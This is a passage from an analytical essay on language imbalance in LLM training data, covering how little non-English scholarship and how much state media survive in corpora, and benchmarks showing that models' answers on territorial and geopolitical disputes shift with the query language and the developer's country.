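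Hugging Face tested the language thresholds for FinePDFs by training small models with and without them. Dropping documents whose language was uncertain improved scores in Arabic and Russian and made little or no difference in Chinese. These results are reassuring about the quality of the remaining documents, but the tests would hardly detect a loss of journal articles.

Hugging Face sent 368.8 million PDFs to optical character recognition to extract their text, and 13.7% of them failed, compared with 1% of the PDFs that didn't need it. If scanned journals fail at the average rate, they lose about one article in seven at this step. The figures aren't broken down by language or type of document, but small journals with back catalogues on paper are more likely than large publishers to post scans. Some of the software for repairing extracted text also works best in a few languages. Langlais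 and colleagues, for example, expect their tool for recovering the structure of damaged text to work in the main European languages.

Ai2 trained its quality classifier to prefer web pages that resemble chatbot conversations and simple explanations from Reddit, all in English. It discarded the lowest-scoring 40% of pages on each topic and repeated the best ones up to seven times. Ai2 applied the classifier after the language filter had removed almost all Vietnamese text, so any bias against Vietnamese would have had little effect.

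For the "educational" edition of FinePDFs, Hugging Face scored documents in 70 languages and kept the top 10% in each. A classifier that scored all Vietnamese documents low would therefore not reduce the number kept, but it could still select the wrong ones. Keeping only a tenth also leaves very little text in languages with small collections. The team had too few tokens left in Chinese and Arabic to run its usual test on the filtered text.

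Common Corpus leaves out every paper without a suitable open licence. Many small journals let anyone read their articles without stating what else readers may do with them, so those articles don't qualify. OpenAlex's licence records may also be incomplete for such journals.

Licensing deals probably favour English as well. In 2024 Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, gave Microsoft access to some of its content for an initial fee of more than $10 million. Wiley reported $23 million from a similar deal with a company it did not name. Informa and Wiley publish mostly in English. But restrictions on crawling may remove more English text than text in other languages. Langlais and colleagues cite an estimate that website terms now restrict crawling for 45% of C4, a standard corpus of English web pages, and that the restrictions affect good sources most. Nobody has published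 a count that shows how these effects balance out.

### From index to corpus: a rough calculation

Common Corpus draws most of its scientific part from OpenAlex, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much of a language's scholarship is left out of the corpus. The example below uses a hypothetical language with 4% of the articles in OpenAlex, which is a generous share because no language except English reaches 5%.

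| Figure | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| English share of OpenAlex articles | 68% | Céspedes and colleagues' corrected estimate for 2000–2020 |
| Example language's share of OpenAlex articles | 4% | Assumed |
| English share of scientific documents in Common Corpus | 85% | Reported by Langlais and colleagues, as "nearly 85%" |
| Share of those documents that came from OpenAlex | 100% | Assumed; the true figure is lower |
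| Example language's losses | Same as the non-English average | Assumed |
| Length of articles | Same in every language | Assumed |
| Scholarly share of the whole training mix | 13.6% | Assumed, using the PDF share in Olmo 3 |

In OpenAlex there are 32 non-English articles for every 68 English ones. In the corpus there are 15 for every 85. A non-English article's chance of getting in, relative to an English one's, is therefore

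(15 ÷ 85) ÷ (32 ÷ 68) = 0.375.

So it is a bit more than a third as likely to end up in the corpus. The example language's share of the scientific documents is then

(4 × 0.375) ÷ (68 + 32 × 0.375) = 1.5 ÷ 80 ≈ 1.9%,

and its scholarship makes up 1.9% × 13.6%, or about 0.26%, of the whole training mix. In a mix the size of Olmo 3's, that would be 15 billion tokens on all subjects together, from oak trees to international law.

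The factor of 0.375 combines the effects of everything between the index and the corpus, including licences, dead links and failed downloads. It is probably too high for papers that came through OpenAlex, because the separate French, Spanish and German collections raise the non-English share.

The calculated share is certainly too high for Chinese, if Chinese makes up about 4% of OpenAlex. The calculation gives Chinese scholarship 1.9% of 281 billion tokens, or about 5.3 billion, but Common Corpus has only 2.2 billion tokens of Chinese of any kind. Even if all of them came from journals, the share would be 0.8%. An average for all non-English papers hides a large difference between French, which has a national repository that AI developers use, and Chinese, most of whose journals are in a commercial database.

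The amount of non-English scholarship in Olmo 3's training data is roughly zero, whatever the index contains. A developer's decision about which languages to keep can have a larger effect than all the earlier losses combined.

### The language mix of models with undisclosed data

According to published figures given in *MEXA* (2024), English made up more than 92% of GPT-3's training text and 89.7% of Llama 2's. Most later developers have not released such figures.

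Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, used the text that models produce to estimate the share of each language in their training data. A model trained to predict text should produce each language about as often as that language appeared in its training data. They used open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in versions that had been through pretraining only. They gave each model only the marker for the start of a document and let it write 1,000 tokens. They repeated this 100,000 times per model, then used a detector to identify the language of each output and of 100,000 documents from Common Crawl.

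Estimated share of text, in percent:

| | English | Chinese | Russian | Languages outside the crawl's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 43.0 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 92.3 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 74.9 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 7.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | 77.7 | 16.2 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 73.4 | 22.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Vietnamese belongs in the last column. Russian is the second most common language in the crawl but is nearly absent from every model's output. Qwen 3, from a Chinese company, has more than five times the crawl's share of Chinese, yet almost three quarters of its output is in English.

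Takase and Honda checked the method on models whose language mix they could find out. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the languages in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. It was 0.77 and 0.80 for two sizes of Llama 2, 0.71 for an early Olmo model and just over 0.6 for two Japanese models. That is decent evidence that the method gets the order of the languages roughly right, but much weaker evidence for the percentages, because a list could have the right order and still put English at 90% instead of 75%. Some of the "English" may also be computer code, which the detector has no separate label for. I would trust the large gap between the crawl and the models, but not the difference between 73% and 78%.

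The language mix matters because a model's general ability does not seem to guarantee knowledge tied to a particular language. Takase and Honda compared models on Japanese mathematics problems and on quizzes about Japan. Mathematics scores rose with the total amount of training in any language, while quiz scores rose with the amount of training in Japanese. On one quiz, Sarashina 2.2, a Japanese model with 3 billion parameters, scored 52%, while the chat version of Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters scored 27%. They estimate that Sarashina was trained on about sixteen times as much Japanese text. However, Qwen scored slightly higher on another of the three quizzes, and the overall trend has a lot of scatter. The quizzes test general knowledge of Japan, so the results apply to scholarship about disputes only by analogy.

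### What outsiders cannot know about closed models

Takase and Honda's method does not work on closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, because it needs a model that has only been pretrained, and the companies offer only assistants that have also been through post-training. Post-training changes what a model writes when it has no instructions, and for the fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, the rank correlation fell to about 0.6. Asking an assistant about its training data does not solve the problem, because it has no reliable record of what it learned from.

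Even a perfect estimate of how much training text is in each language would not show how much of it is scholarship. A model could be trained on a great deal of Vietnamese text that includes no Vietnamese history journals. Outsiders also can't tell which publishers' archives a company has licensed, whether those include journals in languages other than English, or how often the company repeated or discarded such papers in training.

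OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have probably not removed non-English papers as thoroughly as Ai2 did for Olmo 3, so Olmo 3 is a poor guide to their models in this respect. Ai2 built Olmo 3 for research and judged it mostly on English tests, whereas the other three sell to customers all over the world and have a commercial reason to keep text in other languages. But a company can serve Vietnamese customers quite well with Vietnamese news, websites and translated conversations, so it has little commercial reason to include the work of Vietnamese historians.

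## How much state-controlled media is in training corpora

A model trained without Vietnamese history journals still learns about the Spratlys from whatever other Vietnamese text is in its corpus, some of which comes from the government. Governments want people to read the news they publish, so they seldom charge for it. Many commercial newspapers do charge, and *The New York Times* is suing to stop AI companies from using its articles without payment. Official text can therefore make up a larger share of a corpus than of what people read.

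The effect should be largest in languages with little text online, where a few official websites that publish a lot can supply a noticeable share of that text. Search engines have a similar problem, which GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) calls a "data void". If mainstream outlets don't cover a topic, a search returns whatever pages exist, including ones created to mislead.

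Two audits from 2026 estimate how much state media is in training corpora. Both count news and ordinary web pages, and neither measures scholarship.

### Official text on ordinary Chinese websites

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, an open training corpus made from Common Crawl, for text that the Chinese state had written or selected. They compared the corpus with two collections of official articles. The first has about 531,000 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that an earlier study had traced to scripts from the Communist Party's Publicity Department or another central body. The second has about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas and carries approved news.

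To find copied text, the team cut each document into overlapping sequences of five words and compared the counts:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the number of times sequence *i* occurs in the first and second document. The score is 0 if the documents have no sequence in common and 1 if they are identical. The team counted 0.2 or more as a match. Two documents with 500 different sequences each would need at least 100 in common to match.

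Two research assistants read a sample of pairs to check this threshold. For scores between 0.2 and 0.3, one judged that in 86% of pairs, one text had copied the other or both had copied a shared source. The other assistant put the figure at 95%. Often the web page was a jumble of unrelated items that included an official passage, and most matches were not reprints of whole articles.

By this measure, 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents, or 1.64%, contain state-coordinated text. The share is about the same for pages about football or the weather, but it rises to between about 3% and 24% for pages that name political leaders and institutions, depending on the name. So a model trained on this corpus learns about Chinese politics from documents that are much more likely than average to contain official text.

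The study did not test any territorial disputes as search terms. The closest term was the foreign ministry's spokesperson, whose statements on the South China Sea tend to repeat the same wording. Pages about the Spratlys may well match at a high rate too.

Waight and colleagues point out that the matched documents outnumber those from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. This ratio exaggerates the difference because it compares copies anywhere on the web with pages on a single site. When the team searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, 0.13% of documents matched, which gives a fairer ratio of about 12 to 1.

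Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news website. China's cabinet and the state news agency Xinhua run two of the sites with the most matches, but the top ten also include a fiction-reading site and a machine manufacturer's site. The researchers think most of the text spreads because other websites repeat standard official phrasing. A developer who removed every known government and news site would therefore leave most of the matched text in the corpus.

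### Official phrases that commercial models can complete

OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it in the models' output. Models sometimes reproduce passages that occurred many times in training. The team used a statistical method to pick the 1,000 20-word phrases that best distinguish state-coordinated articles from the rest of CulturaX, and 1,000 phrases typical of the rest. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real one.

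For this comparison, the team counted the characters one has to add, delete or replace to turn one text into the other (the edit distance) and divided that number by the length of the longer text. It treated a phrase as memorised if the result was below 0.4.

The five models, all versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Claude 3, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the official phrases, at least as high as their rate for the ordinary ones. These rates are relatively high because models can reproduce very little of their training text, about 1% by one estimate for an older open model. The team replicated the result with the newest models available when the paper came out. With a stricter threshold of 0.2, the rates fell by about half.

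Could the official phrases just be easier to guess? To find out, the team calculated the entropy of each opening:

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

where p(x) is the share of times that the opening continues with the ending x. Entropy is zero if an opening always continues in the same way. That was true of 44% of the ordinary openings but only 6% of the official ones, so the official phrases were harder to guess. Many of the ordinary phrases seem to be website boilerplate, such as notices that an article does not represent the site's views.

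A model that can complete a slogan may still never have been trained on a state newspaper, because many of the official phrases contain formulas such as "Xi Jinping Thought on Socialism with Chinese Characteristics for a New Era", which also appear in school essays and company reports. So the team ran a harder test, using random three-sentence passages from 6,499 scripted articles, each printed by at least 30 newspapers on the same day. Together, the models completed 37 different passages. Claude Opus completed the most, 26, or about 0.4% of those in the test, one of them exactly.

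Some of the 37 are telegrams of condolence from Xi, which follow such a fixed form that a model might compose one without having seen it. The rest are good evidence that the training data included some state articles, but they reveal little about how many. To examine whether such articles change a model's answers, the team separately trained models on them and compared answers across languages.

### State media by language and country

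In October 2026, Li, Haider and colleagues extended the count far beyond China in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. They searched FineWeb and FineWeb2, Hugging Face's English and multilingual web corpora, for pages from state media. Bryan Li, the first author, also led the earlier study of 251 disputed territories.

The list of outlets came from State Media Monitor, a database that classifies state and public media by their funding, ownership and editorial control. The team used a language model to generate candidate web addresses for the outlets, then checked them by hand. This gave 1,183 addresses, and the team extracted both corpora's pages from those sites. The resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia, has 118 million articles from 136 countries.

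"State media" in this audit includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. The team counts an outlet as controlled if State Media Monitor classifies it as state-controlled or as a public or private company that the state has captured. The 118 million also include repeats, mainly of English pages that appeared in several crawls. Without repeats there are 58 million, but the larger number describes the training text better because the copies are in the corpus too.

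| Language | Pages in FineWeb2 | Share from state media | Controlled share of state-media pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Hausa | 570,000 | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Vietnamese | 61.1 million | 2.0% | 97.8% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

The Uyghur figure is a large share of only about 30,000 pages, and some of the state-media pages may not be Chinese propaganda. The audit does not report which countries supply each language, and it has no control label for about 40% of the Uyghur state-media pages. It also counts Radio Free Asia as controlled, so some of the pages may come from that US-funded broadcaster, whose long-running Uyghur service is very critical of Beijing.

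Nearly all the state-media text in Hausa, a language of Nigeria and Niger, comes from independent outlets. Nigeria's state outlets have only 323 pages in languages other than English, so most of the Hausa text presumably comes from foreign public broadcasters such as Germany's DW.

Li and colleagues' figure of 0.2% for Chinese counts only pages on the outlets' own websites, whereas Waight and colleagues' 1.64% counts copies anywhere. Known government and news sites supplied 12% of the text that Waight and colleagues found, which is also about 0.2% of their corpus. The close agreement is partly luck, since the corpora and lists of sites differ, but it suggests that a count by website misses most of the official text. The figures for other languages are probably also too low wherever other sites copy official news.

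For the governments with claims in the Spratlys, the audit found the following numbers of state-media pages:

| Claimant | English pages | Pages in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| China | 2.35 million | 419,000 |
| Vietnam | 1.68 million | 1.22 million |
| Brunei | 249,000 | 75,300 |
| Taiwan | 105,000 | 139,000 |
| Philippines | 82,200 | 946 |
| Malaysia | 38,000 | 7,998 |

Nearly all of Taiwan's pages come from independent outlets, while all of the others' pages come from state-controlled ones. Vietnam has about 20 times as many English pages as the Philippines, where English is an official language. This doesn't show that Vietnam's view of the islands outweighs the Philippine one in the corpus, because the pages cover every subject and the count leaves out private newspapers, which dominate the Philippine press. But a developer who keeps only English text will still have a lot of official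 Vietnamese and Chinese news.

The imbalance is greater between Russia and Ukraine. Among the articles that Li and colleagues compared in detail, 215,984 in English came from state-controlled Russian outlets and 4,066 from state-controlled Ukrainian ones. On most Crimea-related topics, 95–99% of the factual statements extracted from the English articles came from the Russian side. The two sides were much closer in Russian-language and Ukrainian-language articles. The wording also differed. A Russian outlet wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", and a Ukrainian outlet wrote that Russia "annexed" it. The comparison leaves out the independent and private English-language press, which mostly calls the event an annexation.

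### The effect of publishers blocking crawlers

State media make up only 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl. Among those pages, however, the controlled share rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. This sounds like a flood of propaganda, but most of the change over the whole period came from the loss of independent pages. Multiplying out the audit's percentages gives these rough numbers:

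| Crawl | Controlled pages | Independent pages |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2013 | 300,000 | 470,000 |
| Last, mid-2025 | 350,000 | 20,000 |

Controlled outlets had slightly more pages at the end than at the start, while independent ones had lost about 95% of theirs.

The share of pages from state-controlled media rose in two jumps. In 2016 the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady, which raised the controlled share to about 60%. The share then rose from about 70% in late 2023 to about 80% in the first half of 2024 and later to 93%, as the number of independent pages fell several-fold and the number of controlled pages changed far less.

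Li and colleagues attribute the second jump to publishers that block crawlers. Websites can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages they may collect. Common Crawl follows these instructions, so when a broadcaster excludes its crawler, those pages disappear from later crawls. The team infers the blocking from page counts and does not report checking the broadcasters' files. Changes in which sites Common Crawl visits may have contributed, but blocking is the most plausible explanation for such a large loss on only one side.

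Broadcasters may have good reasons to refuse AI companies free use of their work, but if most independent ones refuse and most controlled ones don't, nearly all the remaining state-media text is official. Older crawls still contain the older pages, so the imbalance is worst for recent events, and a corpus that covers every year since 2013 is much more balanced than the 93% figure suggests.

The 93% also depends on how State Media Monitor classified each outlet in 2025, because the audit applies those labels to every year. The biggest problem is the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and other American broadcasters for foreign audiences. State Media Monitor moved it from independent to controlled in 2025, so the audit counts a Voice of America article from 2014 as controlled. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share still rises sharply, from 33% to 82%.

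Correcting the labels year by year would be possible only for recent crawls. State Media Monitor's *State and Public Media in Asia* (2026), for example, gives each outlet's classification in every review, but the reviews go back only to 2022.

Waight and colleagues believe that governments have so far influenced models mostly by accident. That may be changing. Wang (2026) reports in *El régimen chino quiere moldear a su medida los modelos* that Beijing launched a plan in August 2026 to produce and export high-quality training data.

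### Scholarship in the same corpora

Waight and colleagues' lists of websites include two academic sources. One of them, CNKI's search site, is among the ten largest sources of Chinese text in CulturaX, with 77,191 documents. Those make up only 0.04% of the Chinese documents, and many are probably abstracts, because CNKI charges for full papers. Documents with state-coordinated text are about 40 times as common as documents from CNKI.

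The website of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, ranks fourth among sites by number of matches. The academy publishes scholars' work as well as official news, so counts of state media and scholarship could include some of the same pages.

English training data contains much more scholarship than state media. Academic PDFs make up 13.6% of Olmo 3's main training mix, while state media account for well under 1% of English web pages. The reverse may be true in Vietnamese. FineWeb2 has about 1.2 million Vietnamese pages from state media, but nobody has published a count of the Vietnamese journal articles in any training corpus.

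## Tests that make models choose between fixed answers

The corpus audits show what models may have learned from. To measure what models answer, researchers often ask the same question in several languages and make the model pick from a fixed list, because picks are easy to count. They mainly look for query-language effects, where asking in another language changes the answer, and developer-origin effects, where models built in different countries answer differently. None of these researchers set out to test the influence of scholarship, so their results show how large the slants are but give only indirect evidence about missing journals.

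### BorderLines and the languages of the claimants

Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) introduced an early test called BorderLines in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*. They took 251 disputed territories from a Wikipedia list and wrote one question about each, such as whether Ceuta, a city on the North African coast, is a territory of Spain or Morocco. They asked each question in English and in each claimant's main language, which made 726 questions in 49 languages. Because translation software can have a political slant, they translated a template with blanks once per language and filled in the names afterwards.

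The reference answer is the country that controls the territory, according to Wikipedia. Let s(a, b) be 100 if two answers name the same country and 0 if they don't. The scores are then:

- Factual recall = s(reference, English answer)
- C = s(reference, answer in the controlling country's language)
- N = the average of s(reference, answer) over the other claimants' languages
- Geopolitical bias = (C − N) ÷ N
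- Consistency = the average of s(a, b) over all pairs of answers

Suppose a model asked about Ceuta answers "Spain" in Spanish and English but "Morocco" in Arabic. Spain controls Ceuta, so factual recall and C are both 100, and N is 0. Only one of the three pairs of answers matches, so consistency is (100 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 33. The bias formula would divide by zero for Ceuta alone, so the team first averaged C and N over all the territories with a known controller. For GPT-4, the best model in the test, C was 76.9 and N was 63.2, which gives a bias of 13.7 ÷ 63.2, or about 22%.

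GPT-4 scored 70.8 for consistency. Li and colleagues reused the questions, with a slightly different set-up, in their study of retrieval, and the newer GPT-4o scored 79.9 without retrieved documents.

A model can have a low bias score because it lacks information about the disputes. One version of mT5, an older Google model, had a bias of only 2%, but its answers matched the reference about half the time in every language, not much better than the 43.5% expected from guessing.

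The reference also favours answers that name the country in control, which may not be the country with legal title. GPT-4 answered "Israel" for the Golan Heights in both Hebrew and Arabic, and added that other countries recognise the area as Syrian. Those answers are consistent, but many governments would not call them neutral. No single country controls 90 of the territories, so only consistency counts for them. The Spratlys as a whole would fall into that group.

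### Habits of agreeing and disagreeing

Many tests ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. Pollsters have known for decades that people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them, a tendency called acquiescence. If a model does the same, it will appear pro-Chinese to a researcher who asks only whether China's claims are legitimate, and anti-Chinese to one who asks only whether they are illegitimate.

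Not all models share the human tendency to agree. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models thousands of questions about legal texts, first as a choice between two labels and then as yes-or-no questions. In English, GPT-4o chose the first label 63% of the time, but said "yes" to the equivalent question only 37% of the time. Four of the five models also leaned towards "no" when Braun asked whether they *disagreed*, although "no" then meant that they agreed. The pattern was much less clear in German and Polish. Such a bias can therefore push a political score in either direction, and can change with the language.

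### Eleven models on the United States and China

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, dealt with this problem by asking about each statement twice, the second time with its meaning reversed. The team is based mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The paper's 2026 version covers five Chinese models, five American ones and one from the French company Mistral. It uses one statement for each of seven topics. The statement on Taiwan is that a formal American commitment to defend the island would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it. The reversed statement swaps "preserve" and "undermine".

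The models had to choose among "strongly agree", "agree", "disagree" and "strongly disagree". These count as +2, +1, −1 and −2, and a refusal or a balanced answer counts as 0. The team then set the signs so that a positive score always means the American side and a negative one the Chinese side. For the reversed Taiwan statement, "agree" therefore becomes −1. If *a* is the signed score for the statement and *r* the signed score for its reverse,

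net bias = (a + r) ÷ 2

swing = |a − r| ÷ 2

| Model's answers on Taiwan | a | r | Net bias | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with both statements | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Disagrees with both statements | −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agrees with the first, disagrees with the reverse | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

If a model agrees with both versions of a statement, or disagrees with both, its answers cancel out. It gets a net score only if its answer changes when the statement does. Guey and colleagues asked each version 64 times in English and 64 times in Mandarin, with random variations in the surrounding instructions. With two versions for each of seven topics, and 11 models, that makes 19,712 responses.

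Mistral's model illustrates this best. It agreed with nearly everything, averaging +1.22 before the signs were adjusted for which side each statement favored, yet its net bias was only +0.05. Testing it only with statements that favored one side could have made it look strongly partisan. Calling it neutral would still be generous, because it will probably agree with a user's leading question whichever side the question favors.

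Another claim by Guey and colleagues looks wrong. They report a swing of 0.22 for both Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen, and conclude that the two are equally agreeable but that only Qwen, with a net bias of −0.73, is biased. By their own formula, the swing on one topic is the average unsigned agreement with the two versions, so Mistral's should be at least 1.22. The reported figure is probably low because "agree" counts for the American side on four topics and for the Chinese side on three, so most of the swing cancels out in the average over topics. Qwen tended to disagree, with an average of −0.54. This apparent mistake does not affect the net scores.

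### The shift in Mandarin

All 11 models moved towards China's side when the question was in Mandarin. The average shift was −0.84 on a scale from −2 to +2, and individual models moved by between 0.49 and 1.32. The team repeated the test in Portuguese to check whether any language other than English would have the same effect. The average shift was −0.12, and only eight of the models moved towards China, so most of the effect is specific to Mandarin.

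*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 17 models on Taiwan's sovereignty and found that several Western models scored worse in Chinese than in English, and that only two had perfect scores in both. A perfect score requires rejecting Beijing's position every time, so the scores measure agreement with one side of the dispute.

For the South China Sea, Guey and colleagues asked whether China's claims "rest more on legitimate sovereign rights than on unlawful expansion", and the reverse. The average scores were:

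| Model | Developer's country | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | US | +1.50 | −0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | US | +1.27 | +0.05 |
| GPT-5.3 | US | +0.96 | +0.11 |
| Grok 4.3 | US | +0.20 | −1.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | US | 0.00 | −0.70 |
| Mistral Small | France | +0.41 | −1.32 |
| ByteDance Seed 2.0 Lite | China | +0.22 | −0.54 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | China | +0.14 | −1.91 |
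| GLM 5.1 | China | +0.01 | −1.30 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | China | −0.38 | −2.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | −1.73 | −1.91 |

The average shift on this topic is −1.28, much larger than the figure for all seven topics. The American models averaged −0.50 in Mandarin, which is further towards China's side than the Chinese models' average of −0.35 in English. Someone in Manila who reads both languages could therefore get more favourable answers about China's claims from an American chatbot in Mandarin than from a Chinese one in English.

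Part of the overall shift may be in tone rather than position. Models seem to choose "strongly" more often in Mandarin, in both directions. Claude went from +1.00 to +1.36 on American chip restrictions, which is towards the American side, and from −0.97 to −1.50 on China's alternatives to the dollar. Grok showed the same pattern. Because the scale combines which side a model chooses with how strongly it chooses it, the −0.84 shift probably overstates how often models change sides. But on the South China Sea, six of the 11 averages crossed from positive to negative.

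The South China Sea statement also fits poorly with what lawyers know about the dispute. The 2016 award covered rights at sea but not ownership of the islands, so a well-informed person might accept neither half of the sentence. A model that had learned this distinction from legal scholarship could show it only by declining to choose, and would score 0.

### How much the developer's country matters

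All five Chinese models had a negative net bias, from −0.35 for GLM to −1.19 for DeepSeek, with an average of −0.75. The American models ranged from −0.28 for Gemini to +0.52 for GPT-4o-mini, with an average of +0.12. The two averages differ by 0.87, about the same as the Mandarin shift. After correction for the 11 tests run, the bias was statistically significant in four of the Chinese models and in no other model.

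The gap varied a lot by topic:

| Topic | American models | Chinese models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives to the dollar | −1.02 | −1.16 | 0.14 |
| American tariffs | −0.39 | −0.77 | 0.38 |
| Chip restrictions | +0.87 | +0.03 | 0.84 |
| Belt and Road Initiative | +0.23 | −0.72 | 0.95 |
| South China Sea | +0.14 | −0.94 | 1.08 |
| Xinjiang | +0.19 | −0.99 | 1.18 |
| Taiwan | +0.82 | −0.68 | 1.50 |

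Guey and colleagues conclude that developers' countries matter most on questions of sovereignty. That's plausible, but each row is based on only one statement. The Taiwan statement is about an American defence commitment, not about who should govern the island. Labels such as "pro-China" can also be misleading. A model is counted as leaning towards China if it answers that tariffs disrupt trade more than they protect security, although plenty of American economists think so too. This labelling problem affects the overall scores more than the gaps between the two groups of models, because both groups were given the same statements.

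Refusals can also hide a model's bias. On the South China Sea, 79% of the responses from ByteDance's model were neutral answers or refusals, which counted as 0. Across all topics, the model's net bias was −0.72 with such responses included and −1.70 without them.

The developer's country, the language and the topic each explain only about 9% of the variation in the responses, and their effects are roughly additive. Most of the rest comes from differences between individual models and from randomness. With only one model from most companies, nobody can tell whether a model leans towards China because of where its developer is, what text it learned from or how the developer trained it afterwards. The gap between DeepSeek and GLM, which are both Chinese, is almost as big as the gap between the two countries' averages.

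### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, went much further on languages, with only three models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test has ten pairs of statements about Russia's war in Ukraine. In one pair, Russia's historical ties give it a legitimate claim to Crimea, or Ukraine's internationally recognised borders do. Chupilkin asked for a score for agreement with each statement, ten times per model and language, which produced 67,200 scores. The balance for a language is

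balance = average agreement with the pro-Russian statements − average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones

The balance runs from −100 to +100. If a model gives the pro-Russian statements 15 on average and the pro-Ukrainian ones 85, the balance is −70.

The balance was negative in every language, so the models leaned towards Ukraine even in Russian. It was −70.49 in Ukrainian, −53.87 in Swedish, −44.97 in Russian and −42.72 in Mandarin. The lean was smallest in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic, at −27.31.

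Chupilkin then matched languages to the countries where they are official and compared the answers with those countries' positions on Russia and Ukraine. Answers leaned less towards Ukraine in the languages of countries with more favourable views of Russia (a correlation of 0.57, over 35 countries) and of countries that supported Ukraine less in UN votes (0.38, over 183 countries). They leaned more towards Ukraine in the languages of countries that gave it more aid as a share of their economies. The correlation between aid and leaning less towards Ukraine was −0.71, over 41 countries. A correlation of 1 or −1 would mean that the countries fall on a straight line when the two measures are plotted against each other.

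Models' poor grasp of some languages could explain some of these correlations. If a model understands a language badly, it may give similar scores to both statements in a pair, which moves the balance towards zero and makes the language look friendlier to Russia. That might be why Sango comes out as more pro-Russian than Russian. Many of the biggest donors to Ukraine are rich European countries, whose languages models tend to handle well, so the correlation with aid could partly reflect how much text there is in each language. Chupilkin checked that no single pair of statements drives the results and that all three models show the pattern, but neither check rules out this explanation. Only software checked the translations. The 25-point gap between Ukrainian and Russian is harder to explain this way, since models have a lot of text in both.

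Zero is not a neutral point on this scale either, because the paired statements are not exact opposites. Someone can think that both NATO's expansion and Russia's own ambitions bear substantial responsibility for the war, and the method doesn't establish how much agreement each statement deserves. The differences between languages are therefore more informative than the distance from zero.

### Rival histories and East Asian disputes

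Historical disputes are closer to what scholars study. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 109 events involving the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union, such as the First Opium War. For each event, the model received a short neutral description and two national viewpoints. It could choose either viewpoint, call both incorrect or call both equally correct.

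For events involving the United States and China, the choices were:

| Model | American view | Chinese view | Both incorrect | Both equally correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 81% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (US) | 29% | 24% | 5% | 43% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B (China) | 31% | 21% | 10% | 38% |
| GigaChat-Max (Russia) | 71% | 14% | 0% | 14% |

The models did not consistently choose their own country's view. The Chinese model chose the American view slightly more often than the Chinese one, and the two American models behaved quite differently. Russia's GigaChat chose the American view over the Soviet one by 64% to 28%.

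Some of this may come from how the viewpoints are written. The team drafted some of them with other language models and then edited them. For the Greek Civil War, the American text names the Truman Doctrine and explains its purpose, while the Soviet text refers only generally to a popular movement and outside interference. A model might pick the American text because it is more specific. Most of the source pages were from Wikipedia, so the viewpoints summarize official positions rather than historians' arguments.

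Salnikov and colleagues also translated the questions into Chinese, Russian and French, and report only marginal differences, which seems to contradict the shift found by Guey and colleagues. But their detailed figures show large changes in opposite directions. For American and Chinese events, switching from English to Chinese lowered the share of answers choosing the American view from 79% to 57% for GPT-4o-mini and from 71% to 50% for GigaChat, but raised it from 29% to 50% for Qwen and from 29% to 43% for Llama. These shares are based on only 14 events, so a different answer on one event changes a model's share by seven points.

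The evidence that models' answers shift consistently with language is weaker for history than for current policy. This difference may also come from how the two tests were designed. Guey and colleagues gave the model one sentence to judge, so it had to rely on what it had learned. Salnikov and colleagues gave it both sides' arguments, which may have made language matter less. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

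Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, asked models about four disputes: the heritage of the ancient kingdom of Goguryeo, which both Korea and China claim; the Dokdo or Takeshima islets; the Senkaku or Diaoyu Islands; and the "comfort women", whom Japan's military forced into sexual slavery. For each dispute they compared four kinds of question: an open question, a request for a judgement in a given role (such as a historian's), a true-or-false question and a choice between two countries. They asked each question in Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English, and people classified the answers.

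GPT-4's choice on the Senkaku Islands depended on the language of the query. It chose China in Chinese and Korean, and Japan in Japanese and English.

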